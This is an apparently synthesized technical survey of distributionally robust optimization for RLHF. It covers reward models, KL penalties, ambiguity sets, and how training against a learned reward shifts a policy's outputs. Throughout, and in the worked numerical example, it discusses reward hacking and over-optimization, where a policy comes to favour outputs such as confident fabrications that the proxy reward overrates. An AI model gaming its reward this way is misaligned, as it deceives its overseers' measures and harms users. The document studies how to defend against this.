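# Distributionally robust optimization and the distribution shift caused by an optimizing policy

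## Proxy rewards, ambiguity sets and the shift an optimizer causes

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the probabilities are only roughly known. The decision-maker defines a set of probability distributions that fit the evidence, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the decision with the best worst-case performance over that set. The method comes from operations research, where the uncertain quantity might be the demand for a newspaper or the price of an option.

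Researchers have since tried to apply DRO to language models trained to earn a high score from a learned scoring function. Here the uncertain distribution depends on the decision itself, which is not the case for newspaper demand. As the model learns to score higher, its outputs drift away from those used to fit the scoring function, and errors in the score matter more.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

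Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so developers estimate one from people's choices. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that has learned to imitate example answers. This model is the reference policy, from which later training moves away. A policy here means a probability distribution over outputs for each input.

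Developers sample pairs of answers from the reference policy and ask people which of the two they prefer. To turn choices into scores they need a statistical assumption, and Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the common one, the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden scalar reward R, and the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference:

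P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The reward model is a neural network that outputs one score per answer. A difference of 0 between two scores means that people are predicted to choose either answer equally often, and a difference of 2 means that they are predicted to choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. Developers train the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs, where r is the network's score and σ is the logistic function. Only differences between scores affect this loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) released more than 64,000 comparisons of summaries and shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

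The proxy reward is the network's score, and the true reward is what the designers want. The two can differ even where data are plentiful. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a summarizer for Reddit posts that copied whole sentences 71% of the time. Their paid labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in 96% of cases. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had accurately learned the labellers' choices, but those choices did not reflect what the designers wanted. A different error arises on answers that the reference policy almost never gives, where the reward model has few or no comparisons to learn from and its score is an extrapolation.

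### The KL penalty

Developers then train the policy by reinforcement learning. They sample outputs, score them with the reward model, and raise the probability of those that scored well. If they did only this, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the single top-scoring output, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This holds even for a perfect reward, and with an imperfect one the top-scoring output may well be one that the reward model overrates.

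Developers therefore charge the policy for moving. The usual measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy π and a reference policy π₀,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

with the sum running over all outputs y. It is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken over outputs that the trained policy produces, and natural logarithms give it in nats. It equals zero only when the policies are identical. It becomes infinite if π gives any probability to an output that π₀ rules out entirely. Ziegler and colleagues held one of their policies at about 10 nats from its starting point, on continuations of 24 tokens (word fragments). At 10 nats an output of the trained policy is, by geometric mean, some 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the reference.

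The training objective for one prompt is then to choose π so as to maximise

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of each nat in units of reward. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to what the reward model saw during its own training.

This problem has an exact solution, and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short derivation. Write the objective as a sum over outputs, add a multiplier λ to hold the probabilities to a total of one, and differentiate with respect to the probability of a single output. Setting the derivative to zero gives

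log[π(y)/π₀(y)] = (r(y) − λ − β)/β

On the right-hand side only r(y) varies from one output to another. Exponentiating both sides therefore yields

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum. Practical algorithms only approximate this policy. Ziegler and colleagues computed the optimum for a known reward and found their trained policies well short of it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

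Training multiplies the odds of output a against output b by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β), so an error that raises every score equally cancels out. An error that overrates one output by e multiplies that output's odds by exp(e/β), which grows exponentially with e and grows faster when β is smaller.

### The worst case over a set of distributions

DRO grew out of a concern about optimizing against estimates. Stochastic programming, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955, minimizes expected loss under one distribution. If that distribution is an estimate, the optimization tends to favour decisions that look good because of the estimate's errors. Operations researchers call this the optimizer's curse, and a very similar problem affects policies trained on a proxy reward.

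In 1973 Soyster proposed doing without probabilities. In robust optimization the decision-maker lists the values that the uncertain quantities might take and picks the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the drawback: the method treats every value on the list alike, however improbable, and so can be too cautious to be useful. DRO keeps the worst case but takes it over distributions instead of single values:

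min over x in X, max over P in 𝒫, of E_P[ℓ(x, ξ)]

Here x is the decision, ξ is the uncertain quantity, ℓ is the loss and 𝒫 is the ambiguity set. For each decision, the formula takes the highest expected loss under any distribution in 𝒫, and then selects the decision for which this highest loss is lowest. The literature calls the opponent who picks P "nature", but this is a device of the analysis and doesn't assume that the weather or the market acts against the decision maker.

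The idea is older than robust optimization. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how many copies to order for a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. They also place DRO between stochastic programming, where 𝒫 holds only the true distribution, and robust optimization, where 𝒫 holds every distribution on the possible values. The useful cases lie between these extremes, so the choice of 𝒫 is the main decision in any application.

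Most current work defines 𝒫 as all distributions within a certain radius of a nominal distribution, which is usually the empirical distribution of the data. The distance may be KL or another f-divergence, which is computed from probability ratios, or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Kuhn and colleagues explain that this approach is appealing because the nominal distribution approaches the true one as data accumulate, so the radius can shrink towards zero and the robust problem becomes the ordinary one under the true distribution. This argument assumes that the true distribution does not change while the data are being collected.

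### Shifts from outside and shifts from training

Often the presumption is reasonable, or at least the distribution shifts for reasons unrelated to the model. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction system trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital's patients ageing. For a chatbot, the shift might come from a new group of users or a news topic that nobody asked about last year. Snow would fall whether or not anyone had built the predictor, and the snowfall is unrelated to the predictor's weaknesses.

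Other shifts come from the system itself. Krueger and colleagues describe a recommender that its operators judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting its users better, or by changing who its users are until they become easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) formalised the general case, in which acting on a prediction changes what happens next, as when traffic forecasts alter the traffic. Real systems usually face both kinds at once. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data distribution after deploying a model θ at time t as a mixture:

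D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t

D(θ) responds to the model, P_t drifts independently of it, and α_t gives their proportions. The DRO formula fixes the set 𝒫 before anyone picks x, but this mixture depends on θ, so the decision-maker cannot describe the distribution without first choosing θ.

When a policy is trained against a reward model, the reward model's inputs are the policy's outputs, so every policy update changes the distribution on which the reward model has to be accurate. This induced shift is particularly direct because it needs no reaction from the public. Ackermann and colleagues show why collecting more comparisons from the reference policy does not correct for it. The best reward model for pairs sampled from the reference policy generally differs from the best one for pairs sampled from the current policy, and even unlimited comparisons from the reference policy only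 give a more precise estimate of the first model. Their argument assumes that the network cannot reproduce human judgment perfectly. A flexible enough network with unlimited data would avoid the problem, since language models give every output some non-zero probability. But developers collect only a few tens of thousands of comparisons, so an output with a probability of one in a million is unlikely to appear in the data. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the resulting error "decision-dependent" because the optimization determines where the reward model must extrapolate.

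An induced shift need not be harmful, since developers train the policy to change its outputs. But training moves probability towards high-scoring outputs, and the objective does not distinguish outputs that score highly because they are good from those that the reward model overrates.

### A small example with numbers

A simple example has one prompt and three kinds of answer. Under the reference policy, ordinary answers have probability 0.9, and their proxy and true rewards are both 0. Good answers have probability 0.0999, and both their rewards are 2. The remaining probability, 0.0001, belongs to an exploit, an answer with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −5. It might be a confident fabrication in a format that the reward model overvalues.

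The mis-scoring is easy to miss. Suppose the developers collect 1,000 comparisons on this prompt, far more than they would in practice. There is still about an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 sampled answers is an exploit. In that case, the reward model scores every sampled answer correctly, and a test on fresh samples from the reference policy would most likely show no errors.

The formula for π* gives the trained policy at any β. At β = 2, it multiplies the weight of good answers by e (about 2.7) and the weight of the exploit by e⁵ (about 148), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. At β = 1, the multipliers are e² (about 7.4) and e¹⁰ (about 22,000).

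| | Reference | β = 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 0.9 | 0.759 | 0.234 |
| Good answers | 0.0999 | 0.229 | 0.192 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.573 |
| Movement (nats) | 0 | 0.12 | 4.77 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.201 | 0.583 | 6.12 |
| Average true reward | 0.199 | 0.395 | −2.48 |

At β = 2, good answers are more than twice as common as before training, and the true reward has roughly doubled, which is close to the highest value any β can reach here. The exploit is 125 times as frequent as before but still too rare to reduce the true reward much. At β = 1, the exploit accounts for 57% of answers and the true reward has fallen far below its starting value, while the average proxy reward has risen about thirtyfold. The stretch of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls is called over-optimization, and it also occurs in experiments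 with real models.

The damage came from the policy's movement combined with the reward model's error. If the reward model had correctly scored the exploit at −5, training at β = 1 would have brought the true reward to 0.90, better than any result in the table. An outside shift of ordinary size would have done much less damage. If new users phrased the question in a way that doubled the exploit's frequency from 0.0001 to 0.0002, at the expense of ordinary answers, the reference policy's true reward would drop by 0.0005. Training at β = 1 multiplied the same frequency by more than 5,700 because of the reward model's error.

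Unlike Scarf's newsvendor, who has no control over demand, the developers set β and can stop training when they like. But they have to choose the ambiguity set without knowing that the exploit exists. A KL neighbourhood of 0.12 nats around the reference is just large enough to include the policy at β = 2 and far too small to include the one at β = 1. This raises the question of whether a set chosen before training can contain the distribution that training produces.

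## Deciding what is allowed to vary

Before deciding how large an ambiguity set should be, developers have to decide what it ranges over. With the prompts written in, the RLHF objective is

max over π, of E_{x∼D}[ E_{y∼π(·|x)}[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)) ]

where D is the distribution of prompts x and r̂ is the proxy reward. Several parts of this procedure may differ from what the developers assumed. Users may send different prompts from those in D, or prefer different answers from the people who labelled the comparisons. The policy may produce outputs unlike any that the reward model saw, and r̂ itself may be wrong about them. An ambiguity set can cover any of these, and each choice produces a different adversary. Most DRO methods for language models let the prompts or the preferences vary and keep r̂ fixed while they train the policy.

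### The mix of prompts

If only the prompts vary, the robust objective is

max over π, min over D′ with d(D′, D) ≤ ρ, of E_{x∼D′}[ E_{y∼π(·|x)}[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)) ]

The adversary chooses the mix of prompts and favours those on which the policy earns a low penalized score. This protects against a change in who uses the model or what they use it for, such as when a model trained mainly on chat has to answer mathematics questions. It doesn't help when r̂ overrates an answer, because a prompt on which the policy has found an exploit scores highly and the adversary gives it less weight. With a single prompt, as in the small example with an exploit, the adversary has no mix to choose, so the robust problem is the same as the ordinary one.

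Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, put an adversary into both stages of RLHF. They measured distance mainly by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so a radius of 0.2 lets the adversary move up to a fifth of the probability. In the reward stage, the adversary reweights the recorded comparisons. For each batch, the algorithm finds the weights within the radius that maximize the loss, then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. In a batch of 16 at radius 0.2, this moves all the weight from the three comparisons with the lowest loss, and a little from a fourth, to the comparison with the highest loss, whose share rises from 6% to 26%. The policy stage applies the same idea to prompts, with answers sampled from the current policy, inside proximal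 policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

The reward models learned from 400,000 comparisons in a public collection, and the main test was RewardBench, which pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt. For reward models built on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, average accuracy rose from 72.3% with ordinary training to 72.9% at radius 0.2, a gain about as large as the standard error. Accuracy on reasoning questions improved most, from 66.8% to 71.4%, and the researchers could not explain why. Average accuracy dropped to 61.0% at radius 0.4 and to 46.4%, worse than guessing, at radius 1. On the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, ordinary training scored 79.3% and beat every robust version. The robust policies did slightly better than ordinary PPO on two unseen datasets at radius 0.1 (68.1% against 66.9%, and 61.6% against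 59.9%), and at every other radius the difference was a point or less.

Mandal and colleagues give over-optimization as one motive for this work, but their experiments test an external shift, from one dataset to another. On RewardBench, they counted an item as correct if the policy gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The benchmark supplies both answers, so a policy that had learned to write answers that exploit the reward model could still score well. They used a gold reward model only to search for a good value of β.

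### The comparisons and their labels

Other researchers let people's preferences vary. They mostly build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. The term with Z cancels from any difference between two rewards, so the Bradley-Terry model becomes

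P(a preferred to b) = σ(h(a) − h(b)), where h(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

and developers can fit π directly to the recorded choices.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, treat each data point as a prompt, two answers and a label. The nominal distribution P₀ is the one that produced the recorded comparisons. The robust version of DPO is

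min over π, max over P with d(P, P₀) ≤ ρ, of E_P[ −log σ(h(winner) − h(loser)) ]

The adversary stands for future users whose tastes differ from those of the labellers. For instance, if most labellers liked short answers, the adversary can give more weight to the few who liked long ones.

Their method has two versions, KLDPO and WDPO. KLDPO uses a KL set and weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ). At τ = 0.1, a comparison counts 2.7 times as much as one whose loss is 0.1 lower. At τ = 0.005, which they used for some larger models, it counts several hundred million times as much, so training would depend almost entirely on the highest-loss comparison in the batch. The KL adversary can give a minority of labellers more influence but can't introduce a preference that no labeller expressed. WDPO uses a Wasserstein set, and in practice adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes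 when the data change slightly.

To create a shift in preferences, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to detect emotions in text and used it to label comparisons for GPT-2, a small language model. The training labels gave weight 0.1 to anger and 0.9 to fear, and the researchers then evaluated the policies at other mixtures. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the weight on anger grew, while the performance of both robust versions changed little. The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on pairs of qualities scored by an existing reward model, ArmoRM. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five qualities tested, including three not used in training.

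Results on standard benchmarks were less uniform. On a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, KLDPO at τ = 0.01 raised the score for following instructions from 0.62 to 0.75 and the score for competition mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the score for multistep reasoning from 0.44 to 0.36. Mandal and colleagues also developed a robust version of DPO that uses a total variation uncertainty set. On Gemma, at radius 0.4, it did better than ordinary DPO on one unseen dataset (64.4% against 61.1%) but slightly worse on the other (68.5% against 69.2%).

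Xu and colleagues separate drift in users' preferences, which they call exogenous, from endogenous shifts such as the gap between the learned policy and the one that generated the data. Their experiments change only the preferences, and they leave reward hacking, in which a policy finds shortcuts to a high score, to future work. The emotion experiment would have hidden reward hacking anyway, because the classifier that produced the training labels also scored the results, with different weights. Any text it overrated in training would also have been overrated in the test.

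### The outputs to be scored

Against an induced shift, a robust objective would train the reward model to be accurate on whatever outputs the policy may come to produce:

min over r, max over Q with d(Q, π₀) ≤ ρ, of E_{a,b∼Q}[ comparison loss of r on a and b ]

The adversary's choice, Q, now represents the future policy. Computing the loss requires people's choices between answers drawn from Q, but developers have only collected choices between answers drawn from π₀. The sets that Mandal and colleagues and Xu and colleagues use formally cover this case, because they contain distributions over whole comparisons, including the answers. However, an adversary that reweights comparisons can only use answers that someone has already labelled.

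One way round this is to put the set around the current policy. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, do so with an algorithm called DRO-REBEL. In each round it samples two answers, a and b, from the current policy π_t, scores them with r̂, and updates the policy to reduce

( (1/η) · [log(π(a)/π_t(a)) − log(π(b)/π_t(b))] − [r̂(a) − r̂(b)] )²

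where η sets the size of the step. If this loss is zero for every pair, the new policy is π_t multiplied by exp(η · r̂) and rescaled, which is the formula for π* with 1/η in place of β. DRO-REBEL minimizes the worst-case version of the loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared set around that round's samples. Because the samples are fresh in every round, the centre of the set moves with the policy.

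But the scores still come from r̂. The KL and chi-squared adversaries give more weight to pairs on which the policy's changes match r̂ poorly, so training makes the policy follow r̂ more closely, including where r̂ is wrong. The theory models the error in observed score differences as noise that averages to zero, but the error behind an exploit doesn't average out, because the reward model overrates the same kind of answer every time.

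Distribution shift and overoptimization are different, though Sahu and Wells describe their subject as "distribution shift, also known as *overoptimization*". Their experiments test changes in preferences. They repeat the emotion and ArmoRM experiments, in which the chi-squared version was the most stable across emotion mixtures. They also trained on one set of prompts and tested on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices. They counted a win when training had increased the policy's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. With a model of 1 billion parameters, ordinary DPO won 72.1% of pairs, ordinary REBEL 73.8% and the chi-squared version 77.3%, with reported errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. This is some evidence that robust training carries over to another dataset, but as on RewardBench, the policy is scored on supplied answers rather than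 ones it generates.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies the adversary within each answer. Its method, DRTO, cuts a sampled answer into at most eight spans at tokens the policy gave a probability below 0.05, which often mark the start of a new reasoning step. It then computes the PPO loss on each span and lets the adversary reweight the spans. The KL version weights them in proportion to exp(η · loss), with η chosen to fit a radius of 0.01. The chi-squared version replaces the average loss with the average plus √ρ standard deviations, which adds about a third of a standard deviation at the paper's radius of 0.1. DRTO builds on RTO, which rewards the policy for each token as well as for the whole answer.

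They trained a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The chi-squared version raised accuracy over RTO from 73.2% to 78.7% on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, and from 18.0% to 22.4% on harder competition problems. On a Spanish translation of GSM8K, the gain was only 0.8 points. The KL version gained more on the Spanish problems and less on the others. Each result comes from a single training run. The benefit of the robust weighting also depended on the token-level rewards. Adding the weighting to ordinary PPO lowered accuracy on the competition problems from 17.0% to 14.2% or 15.8%, depending on the uncertainty set.

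These benchmarks check whether answers are correct, so they would reveal a policy that earned high proxy reward with wrong answers. That makes them a better test for over-optimization than fixed pairs of answers. But Jin and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training, not how accuracy and proxy reward changed during it, and they chose the benchmarks to represent changes in format, language and difficulty. Their closest result to over-optimization is that ordinary DPO scored 24.1% on coding problems from LiveCodeBench, compared with 40.5% for the model before preference training.

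An idealized version of output reweighting shows why it can't correct a wrong score. Let the adversary choose any distribution Q near the policy, and let the quantity it tries to lower be the penalized proxy score:

max over π, min over Q with d(Q, π) ≤ ρ, of E_{y∼Q}[ r̂(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ]

At the ordinary optimum π*, the expression in brackets equals β log Z for every output, because training has raised the probability of each high-scoring output until the penalty cancels its advantage. The adversary therefore gains nothing by moving weight between outputs, whatever the radius. For any other policy, the adversary can push the value below β log Z by setting Q = π. So π* also solves the robust problem, and in the example the exploit would become as common as it does without an adversary.

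### The reward function itself

The remaining choice is to hold the prompts and the sampling fixed and let the reward vary over a set 𝓡 of plausible reward functions:

max over π, min over r in 𝓡, of E_{x∼D}[ E_{y∼π(·|x)}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)) ]

The adversary picks the least favourable reward consistent with the evidence. Where there are many comparisons, the plausible rewards are close together, so the adversary can lower the reward only slightly. If the policy moves to outputs that nobody has compared, the plausible rewards spread out and the adversary can choose a low one.

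This objective addresses over-optimization directly. A set of output distributions protects the policy only if it contains the distribution that training will produce, which nobody knows beforehand, whereas a set of reward functions only has to contain the true reward or one near it. In the example, the proxy and the true reward would be enough. The true reward is never higher than the proxy there, so the adversary would always pick it, and the policy would train as if the reward model had scored the exploit correctly.

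Real developers can't put the true reward in the set by hand. Mandal and colleagues criticize earlier work of this type for leaving it unclear how to choose the class of reward functions. A class that is too narrow repeats the reward model's mistakes, and one that is too wide lets the adversary assign a low reward to every change, so the policy stays where it started. Wang and colleagues define the set by a Wasserstein distance between probability distributions over reward functions, which allows for users who want different things.

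### What developers choose and what the policy chooses

Larger-scale work suggests how prompts and outputs differ in practice. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained NVIDIA models of 8 and 14 billion parameters in successive stages without DRO, starting with RLHF against a 72-billion-parameter reward model. When they included prompts unlike those in the reward model's data, training often became unstable or collapsed, which they attributed to misleading scores. They therefore drew the RLHF prompts from the reward model's preference data and left out mathematics and competitive programming, where automatic checks are more reliable than a reward model. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts lowered accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition by 2%. This is the only figure they give for the effect of prompts, so the rest is an observation from practice, not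 a controlled result.

Developers can remove a mismatch in prompts during training by choosing different prompts. Letting an adversary vary the prompts is more useful for deployment, when users decide what to ask.

The outputs are harder to control, because the policy produces them. Wang, Lee and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of several sizes, using the same recipe each time. With the smallest reward model, which also had 7 billion parameters, the policy raised its score by writing longer answers. On a benchmark judged by another language model, this policy's scores before and after correction for style differed widely. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths stayed much more stable, and the policy had the highest score after the correction. The small reward model's weakness appeared when a policy trained against it, yet on RewardBench,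 which uses fixed pairs of answers, it scored 92.0%, close to the large model's 95.2%.

They could also keep training against the small reward model stable for longer. With a KL penalty, it stayed stable for about 350 steps. Averaging the loss within each answer and then across the batch, instead of over all tokens at once, extended this to 550. Rescaling the scores and squashing them to between −1 and 1 extended it to 950. With the large reward model, they needed none of these measures and set the KL penalty to zero.

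Earlier work found a similar effect of size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones and that all became less reliable as the policy's scores rose. The researchers had trained their reward models on outputs of models with 52 billion parameters, and they suspected that the outputs of much smaller policies were unlike this training data. Such a mismatch can exist before any training against the reward begins. Size doesn't always help. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), a reward model with 32 billion parameters gave better policies than one with 9 billion on reasoning tasks, but the smaller one did better on AlignBench, a test of alignment. The researchers suggested that the larger model had fitted noise in the preference data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses an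 even larger reward model, with 235 billion parameters, that reasons about two answers before it scores them.

A larger reward model reduces the error, and an ambiguity set over rewards limits the damage from the error that remains. None of the four DRO methods above was tested against the shift that its own training causes. Such a test would require training the policy further and further from the reference while tracking a gold reward alongside the proxy.

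| What may vary | What the adversary chooses | Shift it answers | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The mix of questions | External: users ask different things | Mandal and colleagues, policy stage |
| Comparisons and labels | Which recorded choices count more, or small changes to them | External: users prefer different answers | Xu and colleagues; Mandal and colleagues, reward stage |
| Outputs, scored by a fixed r̂ | Which of the policy's own outputs, or parts of them, count more | External: harder or reworded tasks, other preferences; r̂'s errors remain | Sahu and Wells; Jin and colleagues |
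| Outputs, with new human labels | Where the reward model must be accurate | Induced, if the set reaches the trained policy | None of the four |
| Reward function | A low plausible reward for the outputs the policy favours | Induced: overrated outputs become common | Wang and colleagues |

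## Sets built on f-divergences and the outputs they leave out

Once developers have decided what may vary, they need a distance, because the distance determines which distributions a set can contain. Most of the DRO methods for language models discussed so far use KL, chi-squared or total variation, and all three belong to the family of f-divergences. To build one, choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The divergence of a distribution Q from the centre P is

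D_f(Q ‖ P) = Σ P(y) · f( Q(y)/P(y) )

The ratio Q(y)/P(y) is the factor by which Q makes output y more or less common than P does. The function f turns that ratio into a penalty, and the divergence is the average penalty under P. KL(Q ‖ P) uses f(t) = t log t, chi-squared uses (t − 1)², and total variation uses ½|t − 1|. Swapping the two distributions in KL gives KL(P ‖ Q), which is also an f-divergence, with f(t) = −log t. Kuhn and colleagues call the sets built on it likelihood sets. If the centre is the empirical distribution of a sample, such a set contains the distributions under which the likelihood of the observed data is at least some chosen threshold.

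These functions differ mainly in what they charge for large ratios. The table gives distances from the reference policy in the running example.

| Distribution | KL | KL reversed | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained at β = 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.73 | 0.14 |
| Policy trained at β = 1 | 4.77 | 1.14 | 3,288 | 0.67 |
| Every answer is the exploit | 9.21 | infinite | 9,999 | 0.9999 |
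| 1% of answers are ones the reference rules out | infinite | 0.01 | infinite | 0.01 |

At β = 2 the exploit makes up 1.25% of answers but accounts for 89% of the chi-squared distance, because that distance squares the 125-fold increase in the exploit's probability. Total variation measures how much probability moves, regardless of how rare the outputs receiving it were.

### The worst case inside a KL set

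For a loss ℓ(y), the adversary in a KL set of radius ρ solves

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(y)], subject to KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ ρ

The standard way to solve it is to replace the constraint with a price τ > 0 for each nat:

E_Q[ℓ(y)] − τ · KL(Q ‖ P) + τρ

For any Q inside the set, KL is at most ρ, so this expression is at least as large as E_Q[ℓ]. Its maximum over all Q is therefore an upper bound on the worst case, whatever the value of τ. Finding that maximum is the same problem as finding the best policy under a KL penalty, with ℓ in place of the reward and τ in place of β, and it has the same kind of solution:

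Q_τ(y) = P(y) · exp(ℓ(y)/τ) / Z_τ, where Z_τ = E_P[exp(ℓ(y)/τ)]

Taking logs gives log[Q_τ(y)/P(y)] = ℓ(y)/τ − log Z_τ. Averaging under Q_τ and multiplying by τ then gives τ · KL(Q_τ ‖ P) = E_{Q_τ}[ℓ] − τ log Z_τ. When this goes back into the priced expression, the expected losses cancel and leave τρ + τ log Z_τ. Each τ gives a valid bound, so the best bound is the smallest one, and Kuhn and colleagues prove that it is exact whenever ρ > 0:

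worst case = min over τ > 0 of { τρ + τ log E_P[exp(ℓ(y)/τ)] }

Computing the right-hand side takes only an average under the centre and a search over one number, τ. The derivative of the expression being minimised is ρ − KL(Q_τ ‖ P), so at the minimum the adversary uses the whole radius, unless the radius is large enough to put all the probability on the worst outcome.

*Measuring Model Risk* (2013) notes that actuaries call these exponentially tilted distributions Esscher transforms. In finance, τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] is called the entropic risk measure. It approaches the average loss as τ grows. As τ shrinks to zero, it approaches the largest loss among outcomes with positive probability under P, and it never exceeds that loss.

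Suppose the adversary in the running example knows the true reward and uses its negative as the loss. With the reference policy as the centre, τ = 1 corresponds to a radius of 0.125 nats. The exploit's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.016, good answers fall from 0.0999 to 0.015, and the average true reward falls from 0.199 to −0.05. If the loss is instead the negative of the proxy reward, the same τ cuts the exploit's probability to about five in a billion, so the tilt raises that probability only if the loss already reflects that the exploit is bad.

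### Chi-squared sets and the variance penalty

The chi-squared worst case has a simpler form. Write the adversary's weight on each output as Q(y)/P(y) = 1 + v(y). The probabilities must still sum to one, so v averages zero under P, and the radius requires E_P[v²] ≤ ρ. The expected loss is then

E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[ℓ] + E_P[ v · (ℓ − E_P[ℓ]) ]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the last term is at most √ρ times the standard deviation of the loss, and it reaches that value when v is proportional to ℓ − E_P[ℓ]. So

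worst case = E_P[ℓ] + √( ρ · Var_P[ℓ] )

provided that none of the adversary's weights is negative. The weights grow linearly with the loss, whereas the KL weights grow exponentially. At larger radii the formula would give the lowest-loss outputs negative weights. The general dual theorem of Kuhn and colleagues still applies there and reduces to

worst case = min over η of { η + √(1 + ρ) · √( E_P[ max(ℓ − η, 0)² ] ) }

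Outputs with a loss below the threshold η get weight zero, and the rest get weight in proportion to how far they exceed it.

For a sample of n outcomes with rewards z and sample variance s², *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) gives the robust value as the mean minus √(2ρs²/n), using a set whose radius shrinks as n grows. The formula is exact when s² is at least 2ρ(max z − mean)²/n. The penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as a standard error does, so the robust value acts like the lower end of a confidence interval. According to *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016), penalizing the variance directly generally makes the optimization non-convex even when the loss is convex, while the robust version stays convex and closely approximates the direct penalty for bounded losses.

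A variance penalty guards against ordinary fluctuation but detects rare disasters poorly. Under the reference policy, the true reward has a variance of 0.362, of which the exploit contributes 0.0027. At a radius of 0.1, the value that Jin and colleagues used for their chi-squared set, the worst-case true reward is 0.009. The adversary reaches this value almost entirely by taking probability away from good answers, and it raises the exploit's probability only from 0.0001 to 0.00037.

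### Outputs outside the centre's support

If the centre P gives an output y zero probability, the ratio Q(y)/P(y) divides by zero. By convention, that output then contributes Q(y) times the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. The limit is infinite for both KL, where f(t)/t is log t, and chi-squared, where it is (t − 1)²/t. A distribution that gives such an output even a one-in-a-billion probability is therefore infinitely far from the centre, and no set of finite radius contains it.

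Under total variation the limit is ½. Moving a fraction m of the probability outside the support adds m/2 to the divergence for the mass that arrives and m/2 for the mass that leaves, so a set of radius ρ includes distributions with up to ρ of their probability outside. Reversed KL sums only over outputs that the centre can produce. The smallest divergence from moving a fraction m elsewhere is −log(1 − m), which results from multiplying the probabilities of all those outputs by 1 − m. A set of radius ρ therefore includes distributions with up to 1 − e^(−ρ) of their probability outside, or 11% at 0.12 nats.

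Operations researchers call it "popping" when a set lets the adversary assign probability to scenarios absent from the data. *Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026), which plans for uncertain demand for rides, uses KL because it forbids popping. The paper recommends popping when expert opinion, surveys or domain knowledge point to plausible scenarios that the measurements missed. Developers who train against a reward model are usually in that position, because they have good reason to expect that exploits exist but can't list them.

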